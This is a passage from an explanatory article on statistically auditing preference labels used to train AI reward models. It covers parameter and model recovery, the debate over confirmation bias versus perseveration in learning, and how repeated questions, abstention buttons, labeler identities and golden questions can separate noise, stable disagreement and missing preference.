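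A Bayesian fit, which combines the labels with a starting probability for each value, could show excellent coverage here. If it starts with every weight and bias from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, learning that the two sum to 0.5 still leaves every weight in that range equally likely. The 95% interval for the weight runs from about 0.01 to 0.49 and contains the true value as often as it should, but it is as wide as it was before the fit, which shows that the labels added nothing about this labeler's weight.

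More comparisons of the same kind would not move the estimates off the ridge. If longer replies only tend to be more accurate, the problem is partial, and the labels can separate the effects of length and accuracy, but less precisely. As a rough guide, a correlation of ρ between the difference in length and the difference in accuracy multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same precision by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9.

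### Recovery failures in published models

Adding parameters often makes each one harder to estimate. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2026) modeled people who chose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. The parameters included self-interest, altruism, and dislike of having less or more than the other person. To test recovery, the study simulated 73 people who made 60 choices each. The average correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.97 for a model with one parameter and 0.44 for a model with nine.

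The decline was uneven. Recovery was 0.45 for the best-fitting six-parameter model and 0.63 for the best-fitting seven-parameter model, so the form of the model matters as well as its size. Within the seven-parameter model, recovery was 0.86 for altruism but only 0.37 for a parameter describing how sharply people react to large inequalities.

Stanley and colleagues then treated the real participants' fitted parameters as the true values, simulated new choices from them and refitted the model. Some of the refitted group averages had almost no bias, even though the estimates for individuals were noisy. A developer may therefore have enough data to estimate the average labeler's values but not enough to fit a separate reward model for each person. Averaging doesn't remove all error, though, because other group averages were off by about a third of the standard deviation between people.

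In a learning task, the estimate of one parameter can depend mainly on the true value of another. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) simulated learners who made 300 choices between two options. Learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3 were recovered well unless choices were very noisy. But when the true learning rate was above 0.5, the average estimate stayed about the same as the true rate changed, and depended mostly on the amount of choice noise. The amount of noise was itself recovered well.

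The likely reason is that the model produces the same intended choices for every learning rate above 0.5. In this task, one option's success rate is high exactly when the other's is low, and the learner always intends to choose the option that seems better. With a learning rate above 0.5, a single outcome is enough to reverse the learner's opinion. Learners with rates of 0.6 and 0.9 would therefore both follow the latest outcome every time, and no number of choices could distinguish them. This matters for the real data because some of the study's participants had estimated learning rates as high as 0.67.

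A parameter can be necessary even when it is recovered poorly. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* (Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues, 2026) used ratings and two kinds of choice to estimate how much people value rewards and dislike effort and punishment. Each task had a scaling parameter, like β, that determined how strongly values affected responses. With 1,000 simulated people, recovery of these parameters was 0.91 for ratings, 0.57 for yes-or-no choices and 0.04 for choices between two items. Like preference labels, the responses do not determine the overall scale of these parameters.

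A person's average value for rewards, effort or punishment was still recovered at about 0.9. Removing any of the scaling parameters made value recovery worse, so Jaffré and colleagues kept them in the model but advised against interpreting them. An auditor could likewise keep β without interpreting it if the aim is to rank responses rather than measure each labeler's consistency.

### How many labels one person gives

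These tests used 60 to 1,000 choices per person, but a labeler in a public preference dataset may give far fewer. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated about 68,000 responses, or about 46 each on average. They rated two or more at a time, so the average person provided fewer than 46 independent comparisons.

Even 46 comparisons would give only a rough estimate of how much a labeler favors longer replies. Suppose every comparison were between two equally accurate replies that differed in length by one unit, and the labeler's true log-odds of choosing the longer one were 1. The standard error would be 0.33, and a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 1.65, which corresponds to choosing the longer reply between 59% and 84% of the time. Real conversations cover many topics and qualities, so the evidence about any one of them is weaker.

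Ballard and colleagues show that parameter recovery depends heavily on the set of questions. For the two simplest models, recovery ranged from 0.33 to 0.51 with a popular 27-question survey, and from 0.85 to 0.98 with 380 questions that combined many amounts and delays. Recovery was poor again with 300 questions tailored to each participant to bring out particular effects, which suggests that questions chosen to demonstrate an effect may be bad for estimating a person's parameters. With these questions, one of the two models had at least one parameter whose estimates tended to fall as the true value rose.

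Developers usually get around the shortage by pooling labelers, as an ordinary reward model does. The recovery test should then pool its simulated labelers in the same way. If real labelers are likely to have different values, the simulated ones should too, because otherwise the test covers only the easy case in which everyone agrees.

### Setting a pass mark

There is no agreed cutoff for good recovery. Stanley and colleagues call a correlation of 0.71 acceptable, but the length weight in the example above also scored 0.71, even though the labels could not separate it from the bias. An auditor can set a more useful standard by working out how accurate the estimate must be for the decision it will inform.

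In the length example, the developer has to decide whether to rank a reply higher when it is one unit longer but 0.3 less accurate. The longer reply should rank higher if the length weight is above 0.3. One simulated labeler has a length weight of 0.1 and a bias of 0.4. To separate the weight from the bias, the auditor uses the earlier task, in which labelers judge only correctness and see two correct replies of different lengths. Suppose the bias is the same in this task, and ordinary comparisons have already determined β and the sum of the weight and the bias. With 25 labels from this task, the standard error of the length weight is about 0.22, and the developer would decide wrongly about 18% of the time. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.11, and the developer would decide wrongly about 3% of the time.

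An auditor who accepts a 5% risk would therefore require 100 labels rather than 25. But a fixed limit on wrong decisions can't work for every labeler, because a labeler with a weight of 0.29 is so close to the boundary that the estimate will often fall on the wrong side. That mistake does little harm, since the two replies differ in value by only 0.01, compared with 0.2 for the labeler with a weight of 0.1. The auditor can instead limit the average loss from wrong decisions across the range of plausible labelers.

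Jaffré and colleagues simulated pairs of groups that differed by a known amount, with 35 to 300 people. They counted how often their procedure found the real difference and how often it reported one that did not exist. False alarms stayed below 15% but became more common in larger groups. An auditor could run the same test before claiming, for example, that doctors value brevity more than patients do.

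### Why success is a best case

Parameter recovery can show that the code works and that the data would be informative if the model were right, but it can't show that real labelers follow the model. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* says that successful recovery also supports the claim that the model's cognitive assumptions hold for real data. That is too strong, because the simulated choices come from those same assumptions. A model in which labelers judge responses only by length would also recover its parameter from simulated labelers who judge that way.

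The auditor can make the test harder by simulating labelers who violate the model's assumptions in a known way, as Wilson and Collins did with the preference for the left machine. The simulated labelers might tire, or read only the opening of long replies, while the fitted model assumes they do neither. If the estimates that matter for the decision barely change, the auditor can tolerate that mistake in the model. If they change a lot, the auditor needs to find out whether real labelers behave that way by fitting the model to their labels both with and without that behavior.

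## Testing whether rival explanations of the labels can be told apart

Parameter recovery assumes the labeler model is correct, but several models may fit the same labels. A labeler who keeps choosing detailed answers may like detail, may have learned that reviewers approve of it, or may be choosing them out of habit. Model recovery tests whether such explanations can be told apart using the planned data and fitting procedure.

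The auditor simulates labels from each candidate model, then uses a table called a confusion matrix to record how often the procedure selects each candidate. The rows are the models that generated the labels and the columns are the models selected, so a perfect procedure would put 100% in every diagonal cell.

The auditor can't simply pick the model that fits best, because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. Wilson and Collins use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each parameter:

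BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k × log(T)

Here k is the number of parameters and T is the number of choices, and the lowest score is best. With 1,000 choices, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to lower the score. AIC, another common criterion, requires a rise of only 1, regardless of the number of choices. Each penalty suits some models better than others, so Wilson and Collins suggest trying a different one if the confusion matrix shows many errors.

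With few labels, BIC often misses a real habit. Suppose a labeler sees evenly matched pairs and picks the same side of the screen as last time 60% of the time. The auditor compares a one-parameter model of this habit with a model of pure chance, which has no parameters. If the labeler has 46 opportunities to repeat, the habit model gets the better BIC score only when the labeler repeats at least 30 times, which happens about 29% of the time. In the other 71% of cases, the auditor would conclude that the labeler has no habit.

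### How far to trust the winning model

A confusion matrix gives the probability of each verdict given the true model. With real labels, the auditor knows the verdict and wants the probability that it is right. Wilson and Collins calculate these probabilities from the confusion matrix with Bayes' rule and call the resulting table the inversion matrix.

Wilson and Collins illustrate the difference with five models of people choosing 1,000 times between two slot machines. The simulated players either pressed buttons at random, mostly repeated a choice after a win and switched after a loss, learned the value of each machine, repeated past choices whatever the outcome, or combined learning with repetition. They simulated 100 datasets from each model.

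BIC selected the random model for every dataset that model had generated, but only 54% of the datasets for which it selected the random model came from that model. This implies that BIC also selected it for about 85 of the 400 datasets from the other models. In the models with learning, repetition of past choices or both, players look random when β is close to zero, and BIC then tends to favor the random model because it has fewer parameters.

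The model that combined learning with repetition, which has four parameters, showed the opposite pattern. It won for only 30% of its own datasets, but it was the true model in 97% of its wins, so it can have won wrongly for only about one of the other 400 datasets. A complicated model overcomes the penalty for complexity only when its extra parts have a clear effect in the data, so a win is strong evidence for it, while a loss is only weak evidence against it.

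When Wilson and Collins reduced the noise by adding 1 to every β, the models became much easier to tell apart, and the confusion matrix moved much closer to the ideal. The simulated labelers therefore need to be as noisy as the real ones, as in parameter recovery.

The figures of 54% and 97% also assume that all five models are equally common, which matters a great deal. Suppose a procedure recognizes labelers with asymmetric learning (a stronger response to good outcomes than to bad ones) 90% of the time, but mistakes 40% of perseverating labelers for them. For 1,000 labelers who are all one or the other, the results would be:

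| | Half are asymmetric learners | A fifth are asymmetric learners |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric learners recognized | 450 | 180 |
| Perseverating labelers mistaken for them | 200 | 320 |
| Chance that a verdict of "asymmetric" is right | 69% | 36% |

In the last column, most of the labelers that the procedure calls asymmetric are misclassified. The auditor can still estimate the share of labelers who are asymmetric. If the procedure calls half of all labelers asymmetric, the true share s satisfies 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.5, so s is 20%. This works only if the two error rates are right and there is no third kind of labeler.

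Published studies have also had trouble telling asymmetric learning apart from perseveration. *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* compared four learning models, including one that combined the two. When the combined model generated the data, it was correctly selected 47% of the time, while a model with perseveration alone was selected 37% of the time. The researchers dropped the combined model from their main results, which avoided an unreliable conclusion but left no model for a person who has both tendencies.

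### A habit that looks like a learning bias

Psychologists have argued for years over whether a well-known learning bias is real or appears only because the model leaves out habit. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs. Twenty participants saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and another 20 also saw what the other option would have paid.

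Participants learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones for the option they had chosen, and more from bad outcomes for the option they had passed up. Palminteri and colleagues called this confirmation bias because both patterns give extra weight to evidence that the choice was right. A later review, *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, describes the asymmetry as general across contexts and species.

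Kentaro Katahira warned in 2018 that perseveration, the habit of repeating a choice whatever its outcome, can look like a bias toward learning more from wins than from losses. Suppose a win adds 1 to the log-odds of repeating a choice, a loss subtracts 1, and habit adds 1 either way. The person then repeats the choice 88% of the time after a win and 50% of the time after a loss. A model without a habit term can fit these rates only if wins have a large effect and losses have none.

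Palminteri and colleagues tested a perseveration model, which fit worse than the confirmation model, with a BIC of 165 against 155. But their perseveration model included only the effect of the previous choice, and a habit can build up over many choices. Their parameter recovery also went well, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.89 between true and estimated values, but they simulated people with and without the learning bias, not people with a habit.

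In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021), Michiyo Sugawara and Katahira tested the warning on simulated groups of 100 people. Fitting a model without perseveration made people who had only a habit appear to have a learning bias, and fitting a model without a learning bias made people who had only the bias appear to have a habit. A hybrid model with both terms estimated both correctly.

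They also ran a form of model recovery. The true model had the best average score in every case except the one where the simulated people had both tendencies and saw both outcomes. Because the comparison used group averages, it doesn't show how often the procedure would misclassify an individual.

Sugawara and Katahira then collected data from 143 people in each of two conditions, which matched those of the 2017 study. When their model had no term for perseveration, the habit of repeating earlier choices, they found the same learning bias as before. The bias remained when they added a term for the last choice only, but it was no longer statistically significant when they let the habit build up gradually (p = 0.59 when people saw one outcome and p = 0.36 when they saw both).

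Sugawara and Katahira got mixed results from two older datasets. In the 2017 data, the bias disappeared for the group that saw one outcome. For the group that saw both outcomes, it shrank but remained statistically significant overall (p = 0.03), although neither of the bias's two parts was significant separately. They counted this dataset as a failure to confirm the bias, which seems a little strong for the second group. The other dataset, from a 2012 study of 16 people, showed asymmetric learning in the opposite direction after the correction, with people learning more from bad outcomes.

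Palminteri replied with *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023), which reanalyzed nine experiments with 363 people, including data from the critics. Adding gradual perseveration to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias, but the bias remained significant in most of the experiments and in all of them combined.

*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* found the bias when people chose freely but not when the experimenter chose for them. This result could also support Palminteri's view, but a habit of repeating only one's own choices might produce the same difference.

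In the latest reanalysis, *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) examined ten experiments from the same four papers and found a fault in the hybrid model that both sides had relied on. They fitted a model with a habit but no learning bias to each participant's data, then used the fitted models to simulate 1,001 new datasets per participant. When they fitted the hybrid model to the simulated data, they found a learning bias in nearly every experiment, which was spurious because the simulated participants had none.

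One cause of the spurious learning bias was the usual fitting method, which assumes that perseveration is probably weak. This pulls the estimate of perseveration toward zero, so the fit attributes some of its effect to a learning bias instead. Without this assumption the spurious bias was much smaller, but in simulations of one common design it disappeared only with about 7,000 choices per person, while most of the experiments had a few hundred.

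Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimated bias was larger than habit alone would produce, rather than just above zero. They drew 10,000 simulated groups from the habit-only datasets and compared their average biases with the real group's. The real bias was larger than habit would explain in five of the ten experiments when measured as the difference between the learning rates, and in four when that difference was divided by the sum of the rates. The usual test against zero had found a bias in six and eight experiments, respectively. Across all ten experiments combined, the bias was clearly larger than habit would explain (p < 0.001).

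Their results also changed the conclusions about individual experiments. The 2017 group that saw both outcomes passed on both measures, while the other 2017 group and Sugawara and Katahira's two conditions failed on both.

Confirmation bias therefore appears to be real in some of these tasks, but weaker and less widespread than the early studies suggested. Perseveration is also real. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, treat both as established and ask which would survive evolution. In their simulations, learning more from good outcomes was stable in many environments, while perseveration emerged less reliably. The two are still hard to tell apart. *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* reports very weak learning from losses, but acknowledges that such results can partly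 reflect perseveration.

For an auditor, the most worrying part is that several standard precautions failed. The 2017 study included the rival explanation, penalized extra parameters and passed a recovery test, but its version of the rival was too weak for a fair comparison. Wilson and Collins warn specifically against such straw men.

### Why the winner can still be wrong

Model comparison can only identify the best of the models being compared. Recent work suggests that both sides of the dispute may have left out something important, because all their models assume that people slightly adjust a running estimate of each option's value after every outcome.

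*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 people. The best explanation combined a fast process based on working memory with a slower one resembling habit, and neither was standard reinforcement learning. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks to search more broadly for the form of each part of the model, and found that successful models need flexible memories of the past that a single running estimate can't provide.

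The part missing from a model can also be as simple as differences in people's starting expectations. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* first fitted a model in which everyone started with the same expectation, and found no significant difference between learning from good and bad outcomes. When the model allowed starting expectations to differ, the same data showed that people learned more from bad outcomes.

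An auditor can catch some of these failures by simulating new labels from the fitted model and checking whether they show the same patterns as the real ones. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which this check overturns the result of a model comparison. The data come from a simulated learner in a task where the better option becomes the worse one halfway through. One candidate model repeats past choices, and the other repeats choices that won and switches after losses.

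The repetition model fits better because the learner usually repeats its last choice. But when the repetition model generates its own choices, they don't depend on rewards, so it never switches to the new best option as the learner did. The auditor should therefore reject it despite its better score. The other model does switch, but its poorer fit shows that it is also incomplete. A better model might combine the two.

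This test works only if the model bases each simulated choice on its own earlier simulated choices. If the auditor instead gives it the person's real past choices and has it predict only the next one, the real choices let the model follow the reversal, which hides the fault.

A fitted model can also perform a task better than the agent whose choices it was fitted to. In another of Wilson and Collins's examples, one simulated agent learns which action is right for each of three pictures, while a "blind" agent ignores the pictures and learns only which action is rewarded most often. The picture-based model assigned a higher probability to the blind agent's choices than to those of an agent that used the pictures, because the blind agent was less noisy. Simulating the model fitted to the blind agent's choices revealed the mistake, since the simulated agent learned the task much better than the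 blind agent had. A labeler who judges answers without reading the prompts could mislead an auditor in the same way. The fitted model would then choose the right answer more often than the labeler on pairs where that answer depends on the prompt.

More powerful models still need this kind of check. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, trained several predictors on simulated players, including some whose choices depended only on rewards. For these players, a fine-tuned Llama language model gave the actual choices a typical probability of 68%, close to the 70% under the true rule. Xie then replaced each player's past rewards with another player's and left the past choices unchanged. The typical probability fell to 9% under the true rule but only to 56% under the Llama model, because the language model relied heavily on past choices, which already reflected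 the earlier rewards. If a neural network used to model labelers hardly responds to some feature, the labelers may still care about that feature a great deal.

Passing a simulation check doesn't prove that a model is right, because two models can reproduce the same pattern. For example, researchers had proposed that people with confirmation bias adapt slowly when the better option changes and develop a preference between two equally good options. Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed by simulation that perseveration also produces both patterns. The auditor needs a pattern for which the models' predictions differ, and may have to design a new task to get one.

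Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, had 148 people choose between animated characters that reacted with pleasure or disappointment. In one pair, whichever character a participant chose first was pleased only 10% of the time afterward, while the other was pleased 50% of the time. Some participants still chose the first character more than half the time. Giving extra weight to good outcomes can't easily explain this, because that character so rarely produced them. Strong perseveration, a tendency to repeat earlier choices, did explain it in the simulations.

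Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task for the opposite purpose, in which only a learning bias should have an effect. People learn about four options, two with high average payoffs and two with low ones. Within each pair, one option's payoffs vary more. In the learning phase, people choose between a high-average option and a low-average one and see both outcomes. Afterward they choose, without feedback, between options with the same average.

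Someone with confirmation bias should prefer the more variable of the two high options, because they gave extra weight to its best payoffs, but the less variable of the two low ones. Someone who likes risk should prefer the more variable option in both pairs, and someone with only a habit should have no preference. So far, the evidence for this design comes from simulations.

### Three explanations to compare in a preference audit

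Suppose labelers on a project often choose detailed answers over brief ones, and reviewers sometimes tell them whether a choice was right. The auditor should compare at least three explanations: a stable preference for detail, a tendency to learn more from approval than from rejection, and a habit of choosing the same kind of answer again. The habit model should let the habit build up over several choices, and the auditor should also fit a model that combines the habit with this uneven learning.

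Ordinary project data may not separate these explanations, since a habit with even-handed learning can give the same repeat rates after approvals and rejections as uneven learning does. The auditor can separate them by withholding the reviewer's verdict on a random selection of pairs until the session ends. Using the same kind of arithmetic as before, each explanation predicts a different chance that the labeler will choose the detailed answer on the next evenly matched pair:

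| Explanation | After choosing detailed, approved | After choosing detailed, rejected | After choosing detailed, no verdict | After choosing brief, no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable liking for detail | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Learning from approvals only | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Habit, with even-handed learning | 88% | 50% | 73% | 27% |

The learning and habit explanations make the same predictions except where the labeler gets no verdict. The table accounts for only one previous step, so the auditor should simulate whole sessions to get realistic predictions. The labels that get verdicts also have to be chosen at random, and labelers need to know this. If they take no verdict as approval, someone who learns from approvals will look like someone with a habit.

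Pooling data from several labelers can make each choice appear to depend on the previous one, even when no individual labeler's choices do. If half the labelers choose detailed answers 73% of the time and the other half 27% of the time, then in the pooled data a detailed choice follows another detailed choice 61% of the time and follows a brief one 39% of the time. The last choice predicts the next only because it is evidence of which group the labeler belongs to. The model therefore needs separate terms for each labeler's preference for detail and tendency to favor one side of the screen. *Rooted in Choice* describes personal choice biases that stayed stable over months, so the auditor can't expect such tendencies to fade during a project.

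A second way to recognize a habit is to check whether it weakens after a break. In a reanalysis of 59 people's choices, *From single decisions to sequential choice patterns* found that people repeated themselves more when less time passed between choices. A stable preference for detail should be as strong after a break as before it. The difference was fairly small, though, so this check is better as supporting evidence than as the main test.

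Model recovery then shows how many pairs the test needs. If a habit raises the repeat rate from 50% to 73%, about 30 pairs without a verdict are enough to classify about 90% of labelers correctly. A milder habit that raises the rate to only 60% takes about 160 such pairs. If labelers won't provide that many, the auditor can still estimate how common the habit is in the group, but shouldn't correct or exclude individual labelers because of it.

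What the developer should do depends on which explanation is right. If labelers learn mainly from approvals, the developer needs to change the feedback labelers receive, because more labels collected in the same way would have the same distortion. If labelers have a habit, giving each one a separate random order should average out most of its effect. If their liking for detail is stable, the developer still has to decide whether it is a value or a bias.

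## Using repeated questions, abstentions and labeler identities

Withholding some verdicts helps because it changes what labelers experience. The auditor can also change how labels are collected, by asking the same person the same question twice, letting people decline to choose, recording who gave each label, or asking for a ranking of three responses. Each change can reveal something that anonymous forced choices could not, however many were collected.

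### Three explanations for an even split

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to quit their job, and labelers split evenly between a blunt reply and a gentle one. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026), at least three explanations fit this split. Each labeler may be choosing at random, and might choose differently another time. Two equal groups may have stable, opposite preferences. Or nobody may have a preference, and labelers pick a reply only because the form requires it.

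If labelers' choices vary randomly, a developer should average them. If groups of labelers consistently disagree with each other, different users may need different replies. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a better question or leave the pair out.

Saravanan and colleagues describe each question with three quantities. The average direction, μ, is the share of people who prefer reply A minus the share who prefer reply B, so it runs from −1 to 1. Stable disagreement, τ, is the variance across people of each person's average direction, and runs from 0 to 1. Missing preference, α, is the share of responses in which the person has no preference. In the model, a person who has no preference but must choose picks either reply with equal probability.

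The probability that a random labeler chooses A is then (1 + μ)/2, which doesn't depend on τ or α. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any values of τ and α from 0 upward fit the same choices if they satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For example, if 70% of labelers choose the blunt reply, μ is 0.4. The missing preference could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and stable disagreement anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Every labeler might choose the blunt reply 70% of the time, or 70% of labelers might always choose it and 30% never, or 40% might always prefer it while the other 60% have no preference and split evenly. Collecting more labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish these explanations. If two explanations call for different actions, any rule that uses only these labels will be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

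For an even split, two changes to the form are enough to separate the pure cases:

| Explanation | Choose A when forced | Same person gives different answers when asked twice | Abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two stable camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### What a second answer reveals

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time they see a pair. Their two answers differ if they choose A and then B, or B and then A, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over everyone gives the disagreement within a person. For two different people chosen at random, the probability of disagreement is 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of p across people. Subtracting one from the other gives

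disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = 2 × variance of p

Stable disagreement, τ, is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as the scale for p, so τ is four times the variance of p. The difference is therefore τ/2.

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person disagrees with their own earlier answer 20% of the time, the difference is 0.3 and τ is 0.6. Two equal camps that choose their favorite reply about 89% of the time would produce these figures. So would a group in which 60% of people belong to two equal camps that always choose their favorite and the other 40% choose at random. Asking everyone the same question four times would barely distinguish these cases, because all four answers would match 62% of the time in the first and 65% in the second.

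Repeated questions also can't show whether the people who choose at random have a preference. If μ is 0 and τ is 0.6, the missing preference could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

Saravanan and colleagues caution that stable disagreement may not reflect different values. Two people may consistently read the instructions differently, or one may have a lasting bias toward long replies. A bias that everyone shares equally causes no disagreement, so it affects μ but not τ. Repeating questions therefore separates noise from stable differences, but it can't separate values from bias.

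### What an abstention button reveals

If labelers can abstain, the share who do is α, the amount of missing preference. The average direction, μ, is the share who choose A minus the share who choose B. If 30% abstain and 35% choose each reply, α is 0.3 and μ is 0. Stable disagreement could still be anything from 0 to 0.7, so the auditor also needs to repeat questions.

An abstention button is more important when people without a preference don't split evenly if forced to choose. Suppose 40% of labelers have no preference between two replies, and three quarters of them pick the longer one when forced. If the other 60% split evenly, the longer reply wins 60% of the time, even though people with a preference don't favor it overall. We then can't tell from forced choices which reply people prefer on average, if either. An abstention button removes this source of length bias, but not the bias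 of people who feel sure that the longer reply is better.

Using abstentions to identify preferences works only if labelers abstain when they have no preference and choose when they have one. A tired labeler may abstain to avoid reading a difficult pair, while another may never abstain for fear of seeming lazy. An abstention can also mean that the replies are equally good, that they are too different to compare, or that the labeler refuses to judge them. Separate buttons can distinguish these three reasons. Offering the buttons on repeated questions would also show whether the same people keep abstaining.

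### How many repeats are enough

Saravanan and colleagues consider a developer who sets a cutoff for τ and another for α, then uses them to choose an action for each question. To get the action right on all Q questions with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to have this many repeat pairs per question:

(32/Γ²) × log(6Q/δ)

Γ is the margin, the smallest distance between any question's true values and the cutoffs. For 100 questions, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 3,200 × log(12,000), or about 30,000 repeat pairs per question. For each question, the full guarantee also requires about 120,000 ordinary labels and 1,900 labels collected with an abstention button.

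These numbers are sufficient but higher than necessary, because the proof allows for the worst possible data and adds several safety margins together. If the split is nearly even and there are enough ordinary labels to measure μ well, a normal approximation suggests that about 1,100 repeat pairs per question would control the errors in τ equally well, which is still far more than most developers could collect for a single pair of replies.

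In simulations with 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 abstention labels, only repeats and abstentions together reliably distinguished all three situations. But with 64 repeat pairs, the standard error of τ can be about 0.12, which is close to the smallest margin of 0.13 in that test. A developer should therefore expect some mistakes even when using both.

Measuring average disagreement across a project takes far fewer labels than measuring it for each question. Suppose two people answer each of 1,000 questions, and one of them answers it again later. If the two people disagree on 50% of the questions, the repeated answers differ on 20%, and the answers are otherwise independent, these 3,000 labels give an average τ of 0.6, with a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The auditor learns how much of the disagreement is stable but not which questions cause it.

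The simplest estimate of τ for a single question is also too low on average when there are few ordinary labels. With 10 labels and an even split, the shortfall is 0.1. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction that removes it.

### What can go wrong with repeats

The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first and that their preferences haven't changed in between. Memory breaks the first assumption. Suppose everyone chooses at random, but 40% of the time they remember their first answer and repeat it. Disagreement within a person falls from 50% to 30%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.4, although there is no stable disagreement.

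Learning has the opposite effect. Suppose labelers form two equal camps with firm views, and reviewers' corrections lead a fifth of each camp to switch sides before the second answer. Then 20% of second answers contradict the first, so the formula gives a τ of 0.6 when the true value is 1 both times. Both problems can occur together and partly cancel, which would make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

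A longer gap between the two answers makes people less likely to remember the first but gives them more time to learn. The auditor can choose the gap at random for each repeated question and check whether people contradict themselves more often after longer gaps. If they do, memory, learning or both may be affecting the answers, and the auditor shouldn't rely on a single estimate. It should also help to put repeats among many similar questions and to withhold corrections on the repeated questions until people have answered them a second time. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated answers without either problem, so their results don't show how serious the problems are for real labelers.

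The auditor should also swap the positions of the two replies in half of the repeats. A labeler who always clicks the left reply looks perfectly consistent when the order stays the same, but contradicts themselves whenever the replies are swapped.

### Estimating reliability from labeler identities

To find cases where someone answered the same question twice, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. Storing a code number for the person with each label is enough. The developer can then also compare a person's answers with everyone else's, even when nobody answers the same question twice.

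Shejole and colleagues use these records to estimate the scores of the responses and the reliability β of each labeler together. Estimating both at once is difficult because each depends on the other, so their algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start every labeler at a β of 0.8.
2. Use the current estimates to calculate a weight for each comparison. The weights replace the logistic formula with a simpler one whose maximum is easy to calculate.
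3. Hold the scores fixed and update each β. It rises when the labeler's choices agree with the scores and falls when they don't, and pairs with large score gaps count for more.
4. Hold the β values fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores, in which labelers with a β near zero have little influence.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then center and rescale the scores as described earlier.
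6. Return to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

On real data, the gains were small. In one dataset, 4,091 people made about 250,000 judgments about which of two faces was older, and the researchers checked the estimated order against the true ages of the people pictured. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.0% of pairs correctly, and the new method 79.2%. In a smaller dataset on the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 68.0% and 69.6%, while an older method that also estimates reliability scored 70.0%.

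The gains were much larger when Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad labelers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. As the share of bad labelers rose to 44%, the ordinary model became much less accurate, while the new method remained among the best. But estimating a separate β for each person requires enough comparisons from each person. In simulations with only a few comparisons per person and no deliberately wrong labelers, the ordinary model did better.

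Labelers also need to judge some of the same pairs. If Ana and Ben judge different pairs and Ana's choices are closer to 50–50, she may be less careful or her pairs may be harder. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove that the scores and reliabilities can be determined, apart from the level, scale and sign, if the comparisons link all the responses into one network and shared pairs link all the labelers. A pair links two labelers if both judged it and its two responses differ in value.

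The data can't determine the sign, so starting everyone at a positive β assumes that most labelers are right. Hosseini and colleagues tested a similar assumption with four simulated labelers who compared randomly generated sequences with known true scores. Their method started with equal scores and equal trust in everyone, so its first update was roughly a majority vote. With three reliable labelers and one who tended to choose the worse option, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable labeler and three contrary ones, it found the reversed direction every time. With three reliable labelers but large random starting scores, it found the correct direction in 36% of runs.

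Age and reading difficulty have correct answers, but preferences such as a liking for brief replies do not, so relying on a majority vote can mean treating a difference in values as an error. If 70% of labelers like detailed replies and 30% like brief ones, a model with one shared set of scores may give the minority a negative β and count their choices as evidence for detail. Similarly, if most labelers share a bias toward length, the few without it will seem unreliable.

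Repeating questions can help distinguish careless labelers, who often contradict themselves, from labelers with unusual but firm values, who don't. An auditor should therefore check whether a labeler's repeated answers agree before treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of unreliability.

### Questions with known answers

A developer can avoid relying on the majority by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. For example, one reply might give the right dose of a common medicine and the other a dangerous one. Agreement with the known answers measures reliability directly and determines the sign, even if most labelers are careless or contrary. Shejole and colleagues point out that such questions may not exist for a task and that using them can be inefficient and costly. Earlier screening with such questions may also have reduced the gains in the face study, because the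 dataset's collectors had already removed workers who failed questions with large age gaps.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) derives two criteria for choosing golden questions from its theory. The answers should be nearly certain, and the questions should look like ordinary ones.

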